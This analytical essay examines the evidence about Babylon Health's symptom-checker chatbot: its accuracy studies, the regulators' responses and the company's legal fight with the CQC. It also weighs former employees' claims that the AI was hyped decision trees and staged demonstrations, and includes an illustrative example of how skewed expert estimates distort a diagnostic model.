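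Babylon's 2018 study had the opposite bias from Watkins's tests because, as Coiera pointed out, its cases covered conditions already included in the software. Which?'s *Ada, Babylon and WebMD* (2021) reports a later, more balanced comparison with GPs. Babylon came close to the GPs in judging urgency, but suggested the right condition in only a third of cases, against 82% for the GPs and 70% for Ada. The ranking needs some caution because some of the researchers worked for Ada, but that also makes the favourable result on urgency good evidence for Babylon. Watkins's one-in-three figure is therefore unlikely to reflect how often the triage advice was wrong.

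### "Not one single patient"

Babylon's strongest-sounding claim was that nobody had reported harm in millions of uses. That is good evidence of safety only if Babylon would probably have heard about any harm, and it did so little to follow up users' outcomes that it could easily have missed people whom the chatbot had wrongly reassured.

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people came to harm. If half of them told Babylon, it would have about 250 reports, so a record of none would be strong evidence of safety. If only one in 1,000 did, the expected number of reports would be 0.5, and there would be a 61% chance of no reports at all. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, so the absence of reports is compatible with both a safe product and hundreds of injuries. Neither that absence nor Watkins's invented patients could show that anyone came to harm.

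The five-star ratings have a similar weakness. A user with chest pain who hears that it is probably gastritis may be relieved and give a high score before finding out whether the diagnosis was right.

### Who refused to meet whom

Babylon said it had repeatedly invited Watkins to meet its doctors and test its AI, and that he had refused. Watkins said on *Newsnight* that he had contacted one of Babylon's leaders in 2018. Both may be true, if the company invited his anonymous Twitter account after his own request had gone unanswered. Watkins said the two sides had a constructive conversation at the Royal Society of Medicine on the day of the press release. But during the public part of that event, Grimes called the findings "old news" and sections of the audience booed him, according to Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020).

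The press release drew a lot of mockery from doctors. Babylon had demanded that a critic publish all his data, but it had not published a randomised trial of its own, and its offer did not cover its own records. Harvey tweeted, "Irony is not dead". Watkins raised a more serious objection, telling Pulse he worried that Babylon's own employees would see how the company treated someone who raised concerns and might keep quiet. Their silence would also weaken the claim about unreported harm, since staff are among the people best placed to notice it.

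### The regulator's letter

Watkins met the MHRA in October 2020. On 4 December two senior officials at the agency, Duncan McPherson and Johan Ordish, wrote to him: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." Carding (2021) first reported this in the Health Service Journal on 4 March 2021.

This was the most authoritative support Watkins received, but it was limited. MedCity News' *Babylon continues buying spree with another California-based practice* reports that he had raised three matters at the meeting: the chatbot's safety, Babylon's promotional claims, and a data breach in which an app user could see other patients' video consultations. The officials did not rule on his individual tests or say how often the chatbot was wrong. They also wrote that several of the issues fell outside the agency's remit and that confidentiality prevented them from discussing any specific investigation,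 according to Lintern (2021), in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*. Planned rules to tighten control of such software were no longer due to take effect in the UK, which left the chatbot in the lowest-risk class.

Babylon replied that it did not believe the MHRA had made any public statement about the product's safety or compliance, or had imposed any penalty. This was consistent with the letter, which was private and announced no penalty. The company did not say whether it thought the concerns were valid. It told Lintern that it complied with the highest standards, had passed several independent assessments in three years, and was applying for European certification although Brexit meant it no longer had to.

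### The Care Quality Commission in court

Babylon had already challenged a regulator in 2017 over a different service, its online GP consultations, which the Care Quality Commission inspected that July. The inspectors were largely positive, but pharmaphorum's *Online doctor service Babylon tried to gag critical report* lists three failings: doctors did not always prescribe appropriately, Babylon did not always share information with a patient's own GP, and it had no system to ensure that patients' conditions were properly monitored. These findings did not cover the chatbot. The Care Quality Commission's report on its 2016 inspection, *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd*, had explicitly excluded the symptom checker from its scope.

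Babylon asked the High Court to stop the Care Quality Commission (CQC) from publishing its inspection report, arguing that the report was inaccurate and that the inspectors did not understand digital healthcare. Emails that the Health Service Journal later obtained show that Babylon also threatened to sue for any commercial damage. According to Digital Health's *Babylon threatened to sue CQC, emails reveal* (2018), the company alleged "an appearance of bias" because the chief inspector of primary care, Steve Field, had ties to two potential competitors.

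The judge refused the injunction on 8 December 2017, and the commission published the report that day with minor amendments. Digital Health's *Babylon Healthcare drops legal challenge against CQC* (2017) reports that the judge allowed a review on limited grounds. But the company dropped the case and paid the commission's £11,000 costs.

Babylon later used a similar tactic in responding to doctors. It accused the regulator of bias, the 2018 complainant of vested interests and Watkins of trolling. Even if Babylon was right about a critic's motives, its software could still be faulty, and it accepted 20 of the faults Watkins reported.

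When the Care Quality Commission returned in February 2019, it found that Babylon had fixed the problems with its GP service. Field, who signed that letter too, asked for some remaining improvements, including a change to the whistleblowing policy so that it included outside organisations to which staff could report concerns. Two months earlier, Babylon had pointed *Forbes* to its whistleblower policy as proof of a "safety-first culture" and said its staff were "duty bound" to take any concerns to the authorities.

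## What former staff said after the company collapsed

In August 2023 Babylon closed its US operations and put much of its British business into administration, a form of insolvency. eMed bought the British business within weeks.

Over the next three months, several former employees told journalists what they had seen inside the company. They had less to fear from Babylon by then, but they also knew it had failed, which makes it easy to remember having had doubts. They spoke mostly about the charge that Babylon exaggerated its technology, less about rushed releases, and little about whether Babylon found out what happened to its users.

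### Harvey's year at Babylon

Hugh Harvey, the radiologist and former head of regulatory affairs, gave the fullest account. He posted a long thread on Twitter the day after the company collapsed, then gave an interview for MedCity News' *Babylon Health's CEO 'Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes'*. The article says he had not voiced his concerns publicly before, but *Newsnight* had cited his criticism in February 2020.

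Harvey worked at Babylon from late 2016 to late 2017. Before his job interview he downloaded the app, which he said Babylon was selling as an AI-driven triage system. At the interview, managers told him the AI engine was unfinished. When he started, he found "just decision trees within spreadsheets". A decision tree is a set of branching questions, all written in advance, such as whether the user has chest pain and, if so, whether it spreads to the arm. The program does not need to calculate probabilities to follow it. Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023) adds Harvey's recollection that junior doctors had written the pathways.

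Babylon started building its probabilistic graphical model in 2017, and doctors supplied the probabilities. The only AI Harvey recognised in the product was some language processing, which could link a user's description of a nasal problem to the nose.

If he is right, the tool that Babylon supplied for the NHS 111 pilot in January 2017 was probably still a set of decision trees. Powell (2026), in *Deceptive Stories About Scale*, quotes press coverage from that month about an "AI triage bot" that would power the helpline. This supports the charge of exaggeration but does not show that the tool was unsafe. A carefully written decision tree can give good advice, and Babylon's tool did reasonably well when clinicians tried it for the NHS evaluation.

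Harvey saw the spreadsheets himself, but some of his other claims are second-hand. He said Babylon chose convenient questions for its June 2018 exam test, but he had left months earlier. He also said the company promised customers features it had not built or even planned, though he had not attended the negotiations. He told MedCity News that he was not a disgruntled ex-employee, and he called many of his colleagues well-meaning and hardworking.

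Harvey's account can look better corroborated than it is because he appears in so many of the retrospectives. He was also the guest on The Sunday Times podcast *One doctor's experience inside Babylon Health*. O'Mahony, writing on a left-wing campaign site, quotes a former employee from the newspaper's investigation of 29 October 2023, who described "decision trees written by doctors, put into an Excel spreadsheet". The former employee may well be Harvey again.

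*WIRED*'s September 2023 retrospective, *The fall of Babylon is a warning for AI unicorns*, provides better corroboration. According to Powell, employees told the magazine that the symptom checkers used decision trees that were "not very complex", and described chaotic recruitment and app design. Their accounts support the charges of exaggeration and haste. Powell does not say when they worked at Babylon. *Wired UK* had already interviewed former staff by 2019, so some of these employees may have been repeating earlier complaints.

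### How doctors' estimates become a diagnosis

Babylon disclosed in its 2018 paper that doctors supplied numbers for its model. A former employee made a more damaging claim in an anonymous email to David Watkins, one of several emails that MedCity News reviewed. The sender said the chatbot was "not AI at all", that most of its data came from "subjective input by local doctors", and that the figures varied too much to build a reliable statistical model from.

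The model calculates each disease's probability like this:

probability of a disease = (its background frequency × how often it causes these symptoms) ÷ (the same product, added up over all the possible diseases)

In an invented example, a user reports chest pain with sweating, and the only two possible causes are a heart attack and gastritis. Of 1,000 people similar to the user, 20 have a heart attack and 100 have gastritis.

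| Invented figures | Good estimates | Poor estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks that cause these symptoms | 60% | 30% |
| Gastritis cases that cause them | 5% | 15% |
| People with a heart attack and these symptoms | 12 | 6 |
| People with gastritis and these symptoms | 5 | 15 |
| Probability of a heart attack | 12 ÷ 17 = 71% | 6 ÷ 21 = 29% |

The poor estimates make gastritis the leading diagnosis, even though the background frequencies are correct. If the doctors overstate how often both diseases cause a symptom by the same factor, the errors cancel out. But errors that favour one disease multiply as the user reports more symptoms. In a simple model that treats each symptom as separate evidence, doubling the estimates for three gastritis symptoms multiplies the odds of gastritis relative to a heart attack by eight.

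Asking several experts for each estimate should have evened out some random disagreement, but it would not have corrected a mistake most of the doctors shared, such as underestimating how often women's heart attacks cause nausea. Correcting that would take data on real patients with confirmed diagnoses.

The email is probably too sweeping, because software with meaningless numbers could hardly have performed nearly as well as the doctors in Babylon's 2018 test. But the cases in that test suited the software, and its much poorer diagnoses in the later comparison reported by Which? are more consistent with the email.

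The sender may also have meant the overseas versions of the model. A former senior employee told Sifted that after a 2018 deal with the insurer Prudential, Babylon had to hire scores of local doctors to enter data for Asian countries. A headache and fever might mean a cold in Britain but dengue fever in South East Asia, so the British figures could not be used there. MedCity News does not say when the sender worked at Babylon, so it is unclear which version the complaint is about.

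Whether "not AI at all" is accurate depends partly on the definition of AI. Researchers have long counted probabilistic models built on expert judgement as AI. But people who read about a "robot doctor", a phrase Powell found in many headlines, probably imagined software that learned from patients.

### Demonstrations for the BBC and for investors

Harvey also described a BBC filming session at Babylon during his year there. The company had no user interface ready to show, and the software often froze and was not always accurate. Staff slept in the office for several nights while building a display that he told MedCity News was "nothing like the actual real product". He said the system had been "jury-rigged to look more accurate" than it was.

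A designer gave *WIRED* a similar account, in which one user-experience specialist stayed overnight at the office to get a working demo ready for a BBC interview the next day. The two accounts differ on how many people stayed and for how long, but probably describe the same episode. The claim about the mock-up is one of the better-supported from 2023 because two apparently separate witnesses described it.

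Rory Cellan-Jones, then the BBC's technology correspondent, had put Babylon's diagnosis tool on the *Six O'Clock News*. In *Bye Bye Babylon*, Cellan-Jones (2023) admits he helped overhype the company and "should have known better". Neither he nor Harvey says whether his report was the one that used the mock-up.

At the June 2018 event where Babylon announced its exam result, Parsa showed a video of a patient getting a diagnosis through a new video-call portal and told the audience, "None of this is a show, all of this will be in the market." Two former senior employees told Sifted that a marketing firm had mocked up the video. One said that Babylon had developed several of the elements but that the portal as a whole did not exist.

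An audience told that it was not watching "a show" would reasonably think the portal already worked, although technology companies often show prototypes and Parsa did say the product was still to come. The employees' account strengthens the charge of exaggeration at the event that drew the most criticism, and it does not depend on Harvey, who had left by then.

### Non-disclosure agreements and dissent

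Watkins told MedCity News that non-disclosure agreements had kept staff quiet, and that without them employees would have spoken openly in 2018. He never worked at Babylon, but he was in touch with people who had. Kampmann (2024), in *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence, and the contradictions of making intangible assets*, likewise reports that managers used the agreements to threaten workers with lawsuits if they spoke out, even after they had left. Kampmann interviewed 81 people, including investors, doctors and executives, but on this point he cites a 2021 TechCrunch article, so he may not be an independent source.

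Babylon also had an ordinary reason to use such agreements, since it kept much of its technology as trade secrets. None of these accounts describes a particular case in which it threatened someone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Fear of a lawsuit cannot fully explain the silence either. Most of the former employees who spoke after the collapse still withheld their names, perhaps because they continued to work in the industry.

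In 2020, early in the pandemic, an insider gave Cellan-Jones a more specific account by phone. The caller said that dissent at Babylon was "crushed", and that the company censored criticism of its leaders on Slack, its internal messaging service, and reprimanded critics. Cellan-Jones did not publish this until August 2023, but the caller had complained three years before the collapse, so hindsight did not influence the complaint. The call was mainly about Babylon's use of the government's furlough scheme to shed staff. The account gives some support to Watkins's fear that employees would keep quiet about safety, but it does not show that any did.

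Sifted interviewed nine former senior employees, many of whom had worked directly with Parsa, and found a similar atmosphere at the top. Several said that senior leaders became afraid to challenge him, and one recalled "genuine debate and discussion" a few years earlier. The article does not give employment dates for most of them. If the change came after the 2019 funding round, as the article implies, their accounts are weak evidence of how Babylon handled its doctors' concerns before the 2018 launch. Another former senior employee said Babylon had commissioned Dominic Cummings, the strategist behind the Brexit campaign, to write an internal report on combating negative publicity.

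Former staff also said much in Babylon's favour in the same interviews. They remembered a positive mood in the early years and a workforce that believed in affordable care for everyone. They said the technology improved, though Babylon struggled to join its parts together. For example, if a user entered in the symptom checker that they smoked, that information did not reach a separate tool for calculating how lifestyle affected the risk of disease.

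Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Echoes of Theranos in Babylon Health?* notes that Harvey and Watkins were describing the software as it was years earlier, and that Babylon could have built a reliable system since. The editor doubted that it had. Even so, Harvey's spreadsheets are poor evidence about the version patients used in 2022.

These later accounts do not include Babylon's side. Neither the company nor Parsa replied to MedCity News or Sifted. Babylon had answered its critics at length in 2018 and 2020, but by the autumn of 2023 it may have had nobody left to do so, so its silence should not count as an admission.

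### Growth and the claims

Powell, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, attributes the exaggeration to the way Babylon raised money. She studied the company's documents and press coverage from 2016 to 2023 and argues that it followed "blitzscaling", a strategy of very rapid growth popularised by the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Such a company raises money in ever larger rounds, and before each one it needs signs of growth and a persuasive story about its technology. Babylon's story was that software could do much of a doctor's work, in any country and at little extra cost. *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?* (Powell, 2026) describes a mismatch between making reliable medical technology and "making a good story for the next funding round".

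One former senior leader told Sifted that Parsa had agreed in private that Babylon should narrow its focus, but felt he couldn't because of what he had promised investors. Parsa gave senior staff copies of Hoffman's book *Blitzscaling* only after the 2019 funding round, so the book can't explain the claims of June 2018. The need to raise money is a better explanation, since Babylon had already raised $60 million in 2017.

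Part of Babylon's pitch was that more patients would provide more data and so improve its diagnoses. Kampmann reports that feeding in more data did not by itself make the AI engine more reliable. He cites one interview at Babylon's London office in 2020 and another with an academic who had already published a critique of the software. A likely reason is the lack of follow-up on patients' outcomes. A chat log records what the user typed and what the software suggested, but not what was actually wrong, so adding more logs without confirmed diagnoses could repeat the same mistakes.

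The Royal Berkshire NHS trust began trying Babylon's triage tool in May 2020, hoping to reduce visits to its emergency department. A spokesman told The Times, as quoted in NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health*, that there had been "no significant reduction in attendances". The attendance figures are hard to interpret because the trial took place during the pandemic. The trial also did not measure whether the tool's advice was safe.

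Powell's explanation is plausible, but she relies on *WIRED*, Undark and other published reports for what happened inside Babylon, so she adds no new first-hand account. She goes further than her evidence when she suggests that the company described its products vaguely to avoid regulation, because press coverage can't easily show why the descriptions were vague.

### The general practice

GP at Hand had a better reputation than the symptom checker. *A systemic longitudinal case study of the eMed GP at hand* (Shahzad and King, 2026) analysed 1,308 online reviews from December 2017 to June 2024. About two-thirds gave four or five stars, and 30% gave one or two. Patients liked the quick appointments, but many complained about technical faults and rarely seeing the same doctor twice. The service suited younger, healthier people better than those with complex conditions. Ratings declined from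 mid-2021, and the average fell from 4.05 under Babylon's name to 2.46 under eMed's.

These reviews are weak evidence about the chatbot because people who post reviews are not a random sample, and most of the reviews concern doctors, appointments and prescriptions. The practice was also legally distinct from Babylon. The administrators told Telehealth and Telecare Aware that it was a separate partnership that had contracted with the company. When Shahzad and King discuss the chatbot's accuracy, they rely on *Forbes* and other earlier reports.

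According to a 2019 evaluation that Powell cites, 55% of GP at Hand's patients had used the symptom checker, but they did not think it replaced a consultation. Many would presumably have spoken to a doctor whatever it advised, and the doctor could have caught its mistakes. The practice's patients were also mostly young, and young people seldom have heart attacks. GP at Hand could therefore have run for years with few of the emergencies that Watkins tested.
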